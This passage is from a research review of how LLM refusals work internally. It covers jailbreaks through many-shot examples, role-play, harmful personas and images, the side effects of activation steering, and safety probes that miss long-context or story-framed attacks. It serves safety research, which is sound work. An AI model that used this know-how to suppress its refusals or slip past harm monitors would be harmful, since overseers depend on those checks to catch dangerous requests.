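Here g_i is the effect that training on example i would have on the request's activation, and η is the step size. The formula doesn't readily explain why drift grows with the number of examples. If every example has the same effect g, the sum is Ng and the displacement is −ηg, whether there is one example or 16. The drift would then grow only if η grew too, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

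The link to behavior is also indirect because the plots cover 1 to 16 examples, while the tests of attack success cover 32 to 256. On Llama, the attack worked best with 64 examples, so adding more didn't always weaken refusal further.

Chen and colleagues reduced attack success on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2% by adding one example of a refusal after the harmful request. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the added refusal can affect only what follows it. Chen and colleagues' interpretation, that the refusal pushes the request's activation back, therefore can't be quite right. The model may simply be continuing a pattern it has just read. As this explanation would predict, the refusal's position mattered a great deal. Attack success was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle.

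### Role-play and its parts

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four wrappers that leave the request visible but surround it with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response. With these wrappers, average refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the benchmark and the model (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-14B). For every model except Gemma, switching to the wrapped prompts also removed a short system message (standing instructions given before the user's turn), which may have contributed to the drop.

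For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. They then measured how much of the usual difference between the two survived the role-play:

retained contrast = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The vector r is the average harmful-minus-harmless difference without role-play, and δ is the same difference with role-play. The contrast is measured along r, where 1 means it is intact and 0 means it has disappeared. In late layers, when role-play had reversed a refusal, the contrast was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the response. When the model still refused, the contrast at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Gemma showed the same pattern, so the missing system message can't be the whole explanation.

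This measurement gives only the difference between harmful and harmless requests along a direction. Suppose harmful requests normally average 8 and harmless ones 2. If role-play lowers the harmful average to 3, the harmful requests have moved to the harmless side. If it instead raises the harmless average to 7, the gap is just as small, but the harmful requests haven't moved. A weaker contrast therefore doesn't show that role-play moved the request out of a refusal region.

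The interventions are more informative. In an exploratory test, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast back at the template tokens, which raised refusals to as much as 100%. They built and tested these directions on the same requests, so the figure is probably optimistic. For a stricter test, they computed the average change caused by adding one part of the wrapper, then subtracted it from the activations of other requests. The table gives the resulting change in harmful compliance, in percentage points:

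| Part reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Response instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The first two rows come from prompts without a persona, and the third from complete wrappers. Reversing the scenario or the instructions worked in all four models, which is good evidence that these activations influence compliance. But reversing the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma at least, the edit seems to have pushed the model toward refusing in general more than it restored the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

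The most precise result involves three attention heads in one layer of Llama. Replacing their outputs with those from the same request without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Doing the same to random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompts into prompts without a scenario raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry part of the scenario's effect but can't reproduce all of it.

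### The Assistant Axis

The persona had little effect in most of those wrappers, but it can matter much more when the character itself is harmful. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used an existing set of jailbreaks that assign such characters. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5–4.5% when given the harmful questions alone.

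To map personas, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. They averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average of the vectors for roles it fully adopted. It closely matches the main direction along which the roles vary, and that direction orders the roles similarly in all three models (correlations above 0.92).

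Steering toward the Assistant end reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis does more than turn refusals on. Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler intervention called *activation capping*, which changes an activation h only when it falls too far from the Assistant end:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

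Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 2, capping raises an activation's value along the axis from 0.5 to 2 but leaves a value of 3 unchanged. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ using results from these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

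Capping limits activations in only one direction, since it does nothing to an activation that goes unusually far toward the Assistant end. Its success is good evidence that position along this axis affects harmful behavior, but position only roughly predicts what a model will do. In Qwen, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across roles, distance from the Assistant in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next.

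Models also moved along the axis without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, and drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's next position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). The drift therefore seems to come mostly from what users keep asking, rather than from small shifts that build up inside the model.

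The movement away from refusal can be reversed. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of someone who trades in illegal financial information and answered several unethical requests. After the user asked for a few ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in about half of repeated runs.

### Images can push in either direction

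Vision-language models accept images along with text, usually by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images make harmful requests look safer to LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. It compared each request containing an image with a version that replaced the image with a caption. A probe trained on the captioned versions was about 90% accurate on text but only about 60% accurate on requests with images, because it labeled roughly 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

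Probes trained directly on requests with images reached only about 65% when separating harmful requests from harmless ones. A uniform shift toward the safe side can't fully explain this, because a new probe could still separate the two groups after such a shift. Some of the harmful content was in the pictures, and the models may not have extracted it as clearly as the captions expressed it.

Zou and colleagues also compared the shift caused by the image with the difference between safe and unsafe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. This comparison is less informative because they sorted the attacks by outcome first. Activations at the end of the prompt partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so successful attacks would look "safer" there whatever made them succeed.

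Their intervention is better evidence. For each request with an image, they set the activation's value along the safety direction to its value in the captioned version and left everything else unchanged. On one benchmark that combines pictures with text drawn as an image, LLaVA's attack success rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6%, and false alarms on harmless inputs hardly changed. The model evidently uses information along this direction. However, the new value comes from a version in which a caption already describes the picture, so the edit may supply information about harm that the model never extracted from the image.

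Blank images make it possible to separate the effect of having an image from the effect of its content. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics. They observed only behavior, but the results are hard to fit with a general shift toward the harmless side:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no image | Harmless requests refused, blank image |
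|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

A blank image made three of these models more likely to refuse and reduced their harmful answers, from 18% to 0% in Claude. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B also became more cautious, so hosting companies' filters can't explain every case. But the blank image raised harmful answers from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B, and LLaVA-1.5-7B also became less safe, in line with the earlier activation results.

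Irrelevant details of the image also affected refusals. Replacing a white image with a black one raised refusals by 22 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This result and the other increase in refusals would be hard to explain if images moved requests toward the harmless side in every model. Measuring activations in Qwen3-VL-8B would show whether a blank image moves requests toward the harmful side in that model or changes refusal in some other way.

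### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers can also shift a model's activations directly by steering it toward some useful behavior. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two kinds of steering on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They derived its vector from harmless instructions paired with either a refusing or a complying opening. This steering raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 2% to 38.5%, which isn't very surprising because the vector is essentially a reversed refusal direction.

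The other vector made the model answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and came from comparing the same requests with and without a formatting instruction. Although it had no obvious connection to safety, it raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, and from 77% to 88.75% under an automated jailbreak that rewrites requests.

JSON steering may reduce refusals because a response that has to start with a bracket can't start with "I cannot". Refusals depend heavily on their opening words, and both kinds of steering changed the model's next-word probabilities most at the first few tokens. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model, but the JSON format could suppress refusals without that change. Forcing the same JSON opening without steering would show how much of the effect comes from the opening alone.

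### From a plot to a cause

Much of the evidence for displacement comes from reducing thousands of dimensions to two, and the resulting plots can change with the number of prompts. Gao and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis with 60 prompts of each type and found jailbreak prompts close to harmless ones. With 500 of each type, the jailbreak prompts were separate from both the harmful and the harmless groups. In another earlier analysis, the same increase in sample size moved jailbreak prompts from between the two groups to the harmful side.

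Xiong and colleagues plotted harmful and harmless prompts using t-SNE, a method that keeps neighboring points together but distorts larger distances, and drew a line between the two groups. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. These figures are almost the same, even though compliance steering increased harmful answers more. The plot also compares steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones, but steering would move the harmless prompts too.

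A probe in the full activation space would be a more direct check. If the probe's score is w · x, adding αv to x changes the score by α(w · v), which researchers can calculate without a plot. The team had already trained accurate probes of this kind on the unsteered models.

A similar problem arises when researchers draw the boundary of a "region" after seeing the data. Gao and colleagues chose a ball that held 80% of harmful activations, but a ball that held 95% would have included more of the jailbreaks. A fair test would fix the boundary using some contexts, then check whether it separates refused from answered requests in others, including long or strange contexts in which the model still refuses. The boundary should also separate them better than a single harm or refusal direction does, since otherwise the region adds nothing to the simpler account.

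Even a boundary that passed this test could reflect compliance instead of causing it. The role-play experiments probably come closest to settling this, because replacing three heads' outputs restored many refusals without changing the prompt. But Chowdhury and colleagues say this result doesn't show that the restored refusals depended on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers could test that by replacing the same outputs while holding the activation's value along that contrast at its role-play level. If refusals still returned, the weakened contrast would be a side effect of the role-play, not the reason the model complied.

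## Do internal harm detectors keep working where refusals fail?

A probe could serve as a backup for refusal because it needs only the model's recognition of harm, not the link between recognition and refusal. When role-play or an unfamiliar language stops a model from refusing, the harm signal may survive in its activations, and a developer can use it to block the request, as Latent Guard does.

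A probe that detects harm from a model's activations can fail for the same reasons as refusal. If the model never decodes a cipher, its activations contain no harm signal for the probe to detect. The probe is also usually trained on much narrower data than the model, so it may fail on inputs that resemble the model's training data but not its own.

How much a probe adds depends on which requests it catches. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a probe also flags 900. If the probe flags 90 of the 100 that the model answers, only 10 get through, but if it flags the same 900 that the model refuses, it adds nothing and all 100 get through. The title of Karne's study of blunt and indirect wording, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, describes something close to the second case.

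### A probe that worked only on familiar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones, using the final layer's activation at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets.

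They then tried datasets that the probe had not seen. In the results below, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval:

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, Dolly (harmless) | Accuracy, HarmBench (harmful) | Accuracy, AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
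| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of requests it flagged. In the first row, the probe flagged none of the HarmBench requests but about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts. Across all seven models, no probe caught more than 30.5% of HarmBench or 43.4% of AdvBench. The requests in both benchmarks are mostly direct ones that chat models usually refuse, so the probes probably did much worse than the refusals they would back up.

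### What the probe had learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases and never sees the model's activations. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Counting words and phrases was therefore enough to do well on familiar data, but this doesn't establish that the probes relied on words too, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, also reached 94–98% on familiar data.

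In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests so that they kept their sentence structure but asked for something harmless, such as how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes' accuracy fell to 8–37% because they labeled most of these rewrites harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form, accuracy recovered to 83–100%.

Sentence form evidently had a large influence, though the rewrites were not entirely natural. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that resembled the originals in sound or form, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money", so some rewrites may have looked like misspelled harmful requests. Paraphrasing may also have made the text more like Alpaca's instructions, which a language model wrote.

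Alarming words caused errors as well. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

A small example can produce both the missed harm and the false alarms. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks harm and the second tracks whether the prompt is a question. In the training data, the harmful prompts are questions at (3, 5) and the harmless ones are instructions at (1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 5), so a probe along it computes:

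score = 2 × (first entry) + 5 × (second entry)

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Label with a cutoff of 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (training) | (3, 5) | 31 | Harmful |
| Harmless instruction (training) | (1, 0) | 2 | Harmless |
| Harmful instruction (new) | (3, 0) | 6 | Harmless |
| Harmless question (new) | (1, 5) | 27 | Harmful |

The model represents harm equally well in both harmful prompts, but the probe mostly measures their form. Something similar may have happened with ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions.

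When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B themselves to classify the same kinds of prompt, the models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the harmful ones and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The paper concludes that the probes are at fault, not the models' understanding. That is probably right for these datasets, although a model may judge whether a prompt is harmful only because it was asked to.

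### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on only two datasets can succeed by telling them apart. Training on more varied data should make this harder. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 17 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, attacks hidden in documents and ordinary prompts, and tested linear probes on each dataset after training them on the other 16.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm detector's AUC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165, much smaller than the drop after training on a single pair of datasets.

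Even with this variety, shortcuts remained because eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so any feature that identified one of them also revealed the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Fomin takes this as a sign that information about the dataset and about safety partly overlaps. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

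In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction's effects, so the user gets the same response as without it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain harmful prompts, again holding out one benchmark at a time.

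They also reported detection at a 1% false-positive rate. To measure this, researchers choose a cutoff T that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed, then count how many harmful ones exceed it:

detection = P(harmful score > T), where P(harmless score > T) = 0.01

This measure matters because most real requests are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate produces 999 false alarms. A probe that detects half of the harmful requests would then raise about 20 false alarms for each one it catches.

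The table averages the results over the nine benchmarks. In the "A or B" version, the instruction asked the model to sort inputs into classes called A and B without saying what the letters meant:

| Model | AUC: no instruction | AUC: "A or B" | AUC: "malicious or benign" | Detection: no instruction | Detection: "A or B" | Detection: "malicious or benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
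| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Asking for a classification raised AUC by up to about 0.04, and the meaningless labels worked almost as well as the real ones. At the strict cutoff, naming the real classes mattered much more in Llama, where the meaningless labels reduced detection. The best Llama probe still missed half of the harmful prompts, despite an AUC of about 0.94.

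In Gemma, the classification instruction may help partly because it makes the directions computed from different harmful datasets more alike. The average cosine similarity between these difference-in-means directions rose from 0.18, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.90 with the instruction. A direction computed from all but one dataset then separated the remaining dataset's harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.74. But this AUC rose to about the same level after any added text, including an irrelevant fact, so some of the benefit in Gemma may come from reading the activation at a later token.

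David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. The harmless prompts in their test came from four collections of ordinary chats and instructions, so few were designed to sound dangerous. The test therefore doesn't show whether the instruction would prevent the false alarms that Wang, Wei and colleagues found.

### A failed probe or a missing representation?

The two sets of results fit together if a probe can fail because of its training contrast even when the model represents harm. Llama-3.1-8B and HarmBench appear in several of the experiments, which makes the effect of the training data easier to see:

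| How researchers tested for harm in Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench requests identified |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | 7.5% |
| Probe trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | 29.0% |
| Probe trained on 16 datasets (Fomin) | 42.8% |
| Asking the model (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | 99.5% |

The model's representation of these requests is the same in the first two rows, so the difference between them comes from the training data. The third probe also used the final layer, but its reading position and cutoff may have differed. Fomin found that reading the last template token instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. However, a probe at that position may partly detect an upcoming refusal, and that signal would be of little help when the model doesn't refuse.

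Sometimes the probe's direction is right but its cutoff is wrong. Aziz and colleagues found that harm scores run lower in low-resource languages, so a cutoff chosen on high-resource languages often worked poorly there, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting the cutoff with one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved classification. With so few examples, this usually worked better than learning a new direction for the language.

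Three measurements would help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Old probe's AUC on the new inputs | AUC of a new probe trained on such inputs | Model's answer when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cutoff | High | High | Usually correct |
| Wrong direction | Low | High | Usually correct |
| No usable harm signal | Low | Low | Often wrong |

If the new probe fails but the model judges harm correctly when asked, the model may form that judgment only in response to the question. The harm signal could also take a form that a linear probe can't read, so researchers should try other layers, tokens and types of probe before concluding it is missing.

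A high score for the new probe is informative only if the probe couldn't have used another shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) addresses this with minimal pairs, which are prompts that share every word except those that decide the label. In one pair, a question about printing passable banknotes becomes harmless when the notes are stage money. Matching prompts can lower scores considerably. Balani and Panda cite an experiment by Schwarz (2026) where a difference-in-means probe scored 0.996–0.999 on harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources, but only 0.590–0.690 on pairs matched in topic and form.

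Other evidence suggests that activations do contain information beyond the prompt's wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts both use alarming words, reached AUCs of 0.878–0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the probes fell to 0.669–0.840 and the text-only classifier to 0.640. A probe cutoff that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probes seem to have learned a real signal along with features specific to XSTest.

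Datasets may also define harm differently. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on one large safety dataset caught most harmful prompts in new datasets but also flagged many prompts not labeled harmful, and attributed this mainly to differing definitions. Changing how the probe reads the model would not fix errors of that kind.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy such probes in its products. Existing designs generalized worst from short prompts to very long ones, in which the harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of code.

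The simplest design averages a linear score over every token:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 2, but adding 10,000 tokens of harmless code lowers it to about −0.94. The harmful tokens look just as harmful as before, but the average hides them. The design that the researchers selected instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They trained it only on shorter prompts:

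| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Attacks recast as narratives missed | Harmless security requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

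The long-context result is a particularly clear case of a failed probe. The selected probe identified most of the attacks without training on long prompts, so Gemini's activations must have contained enough information to do so. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The narrative attacks allow a rare comparison between a probe and refusals on the same inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each attack into a story, and an automated rater checked that the response was harmful, so refusal had evidently failed on these prompts. The selected probe caught 57.5% of them. Combining the same kind of token scores differently caught 77%, so some of the attacks the selected probe missed were still detectable, but this also raised false alarms on harmless security requests from 6.7% to 12.8%.

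Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Detecting harm that other safeguards let through

Probes can also outperform the output of a model trained specifically to detect harm. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of records of AI agents using software tools. Both records in a pair had the same messages and actions, but a change to the tool's description made the action unsafe in one of them. The outputs of three moderation models ranked the unsafe record as more harmful no more often than chance, while a direction in the models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Making the same edit to a tool that the agent never called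 barely changed the reading, so the direction wasn't just detecting an altered description.

But much of the advantage disappeared on new datasets. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B scored 80.7 out of 100 on six agent-safety benchmarks when trained on examples from all of them, compared with 62.3 for the best moderation model. (The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both classes.) When the benchmark being tested was left out of training, the probe scored 62.6 and the best moderation model 61.1.

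Detectors that read activations at the start of a response have the same problem. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on four others. Average F1 scores (out of 100) ranged from 42 to 72 for their own method and from 25 to 54 for a version of Latent Guard.

Monitors that read the response have an easier task, because harm is often clearer in the response than in the request. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with text-only monitors on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.982 and the best text monitor 0.996. The probe's cutoff was also less reliable. The researchers set it to flag 5% of safe responses, but it flagged 19.0% of them in the test data, compared with 5.6% for the text monitor. The probes' main advantage was that they need little extra computation,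 because they reuse activations the model already computes.

Guan and colleagues also tested a probe after refusals had weakened. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which reduced the success rate of two jailbreaks to 5.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions then raised the rate to 50.0%. Blocking responses that the probe flagged stopped about 92% of the harmful answers that had got past the weakened refusals, lowering the rate to 4.2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

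The probe read those answers through a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, so this result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal largely survived fine-tuning on harmful instructions, so it is plausible that it survived here too. Running the probe on the fine-tuned 14B model's own activations, before it starts to answer, would test whether the signal survived and whether it appears early enough to prevent the response.

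## How does training decide which safety mechanism forms?

Safety training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training examples, but different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For example, if every harmful request in the training data contained an alarming word, a model could fit the data by detecting either the harm or the word. The mechanism that forms may depend on what the model could already represent, how the examples are worded, and the training method.

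### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) gave an early account of how training in one language can change a mechanism that other languages share. Li, Yong and Bach used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Their 24,576 pairs were all in English, and each contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt.

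The models wrote 25 continuations of each toxic prompt in 17 languages. After training, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. The relative drop was smaller in Llama (about 69%, compared with 92% in mGPT), probably because training updated less than 2% of the trainable parameters in the larger models. All the models became somewhat less fluent.

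To explain the transfer, the researchers treated the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum:

output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + …, where a_j = f(k_j · x)

The *key vector* k_j determines which activations x switch on unit j, and the unit then adds its *value vector* v_j, scaled by its activation a_j, to the residual stream. The function f keeps a_j small unless k_j · x is large. Some value vectors promoted toxic words in several languages, and the matching keys responded to toxic prompts in several languages. Training in English made these units less active, which also reduced toxicity in the other languages where they were active.

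If this is right, transfer should be strongest for languages that the model represents much like English. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which tests whether a sentence's translation can be identified from the model's representations. Retrieval accuracy correlated strongly with how well the English training transferred. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. However, languages with more pretraining data might do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't establish that similar representations cause the transfer.

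Earlier studies found that refusal transferred between languages only to a limited extent. Toxicity reduction may transfer more easily because it only requires weakening the units that produce toxic text, while refusal requires the model to recognize harm and produce a different kind of response. Later work did find shared mechanisms for refusal. Miao and colleagues found a link between shared safety pathways and reliable refusal, which is similar to the retrieval result.

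### Repeated opening words and a concentrated refusal direction

Refusal depends on only a few directions, which sharing between languages doesn't explain. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes that the number is small partly because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. The study tests this idea on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with 16 layers.

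The argument starts with the first token of a refusal, r. Training raises its probability p(r) by reducing the loss −log p(r). For the activation in the final layer, the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is:

g = (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + …) − w_r

Each w is the vector that the model compares with the activation to score one token, and each p is the probability the model currently gives that token. Training pushes the activation opposite to g, and so toward w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for requests about weapons, fraud and harassment toward the same vector. If refusals begin in many ways, it pushes them in different directions.

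Labunets measures this concentration with the *stable rank* of a set of vectors:

stable rank = (total squared length) / (squared length along the dominant direction)

The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. For the opening tokens, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", it is 1.25, however varied the other 20% are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset would barely change the stable rank unless the most common opening also became much less common.

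Training changes activations indirectly, through the weights, so its effect differs from that of pushing on an activation directly. Labunets therefore took one small training step for each of 60 harmful prompts and recorded how the activation moved. Steps toward a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, which was computed from harmful and harmless prompts. Steps toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. In a middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, as did the differences between harmful prompts and the harmless average.

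This match is suggestive, but the training steps started from a finished model that already refused, so they show only what a little more refusal training would do. The direction may have formed differently originally. Any topic or style that the harmful prompts share could also explain the low stable rank of the prompt differences.

Public checkpoints of the model suggest when the direction formed. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely refused, and ablating the direction had little effect. After fine-tuning on example responses, it refused nearly all the test prompts, and ablation removed some of those refusals. Ablation had a larger effect after preference training, although the direction had hardly changed.

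### What varied openings changed

In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, but varied whether each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time.

With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation during training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If those rates cover the 40 training questions, the difference is seven refusals. The model had a refusal direction before this fine-tuning began, so the experiment shows how new refusals build on an existing mechanism. Starting from a model without safety training would better test how the mechanism forms.

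Labunets also compared sets of 80 harmful prompts in the unmodified model. Ablation tended to have less effect when the dataset's refusals for those prompts had more varied openings. But prompts whose refusals begin differently may also differ more in topic, which could raise the stable rank even if the openings had no effect.

These experiments all test resistance to tampering. Ablation requires access to a model's activations, which anyone has with an open-weight model but ordinary users of a hosted chatbot don't. Labunets gave the attacker an advantage by computing each direction from the same prompts it was tested on, but allowed the attacker to remove only one. Removing several directions might undo much of the benefit.

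It's unclear whether training on varied openings would help refusals transfer to new inputs. If refusal depended on more directions, an unfamiliar context that suppressed one might leave the others working. But relying on fewer directions may help refusal transfer between languages that share them, since languages might have less in common if refusal were spread over many directions. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model on refusals with 1 or 16 openings, then comparing how often the copies refuse harmful requests in languages and harm categories left out of training.

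### Does later training replace the refusal direction?

Developers usually train models in several stages, so later training could weaken or replace a mechanism that formed earlier. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all four, direct preference optimization (DPO) made harmful answers more common than they were after fine-tuning on example responses.

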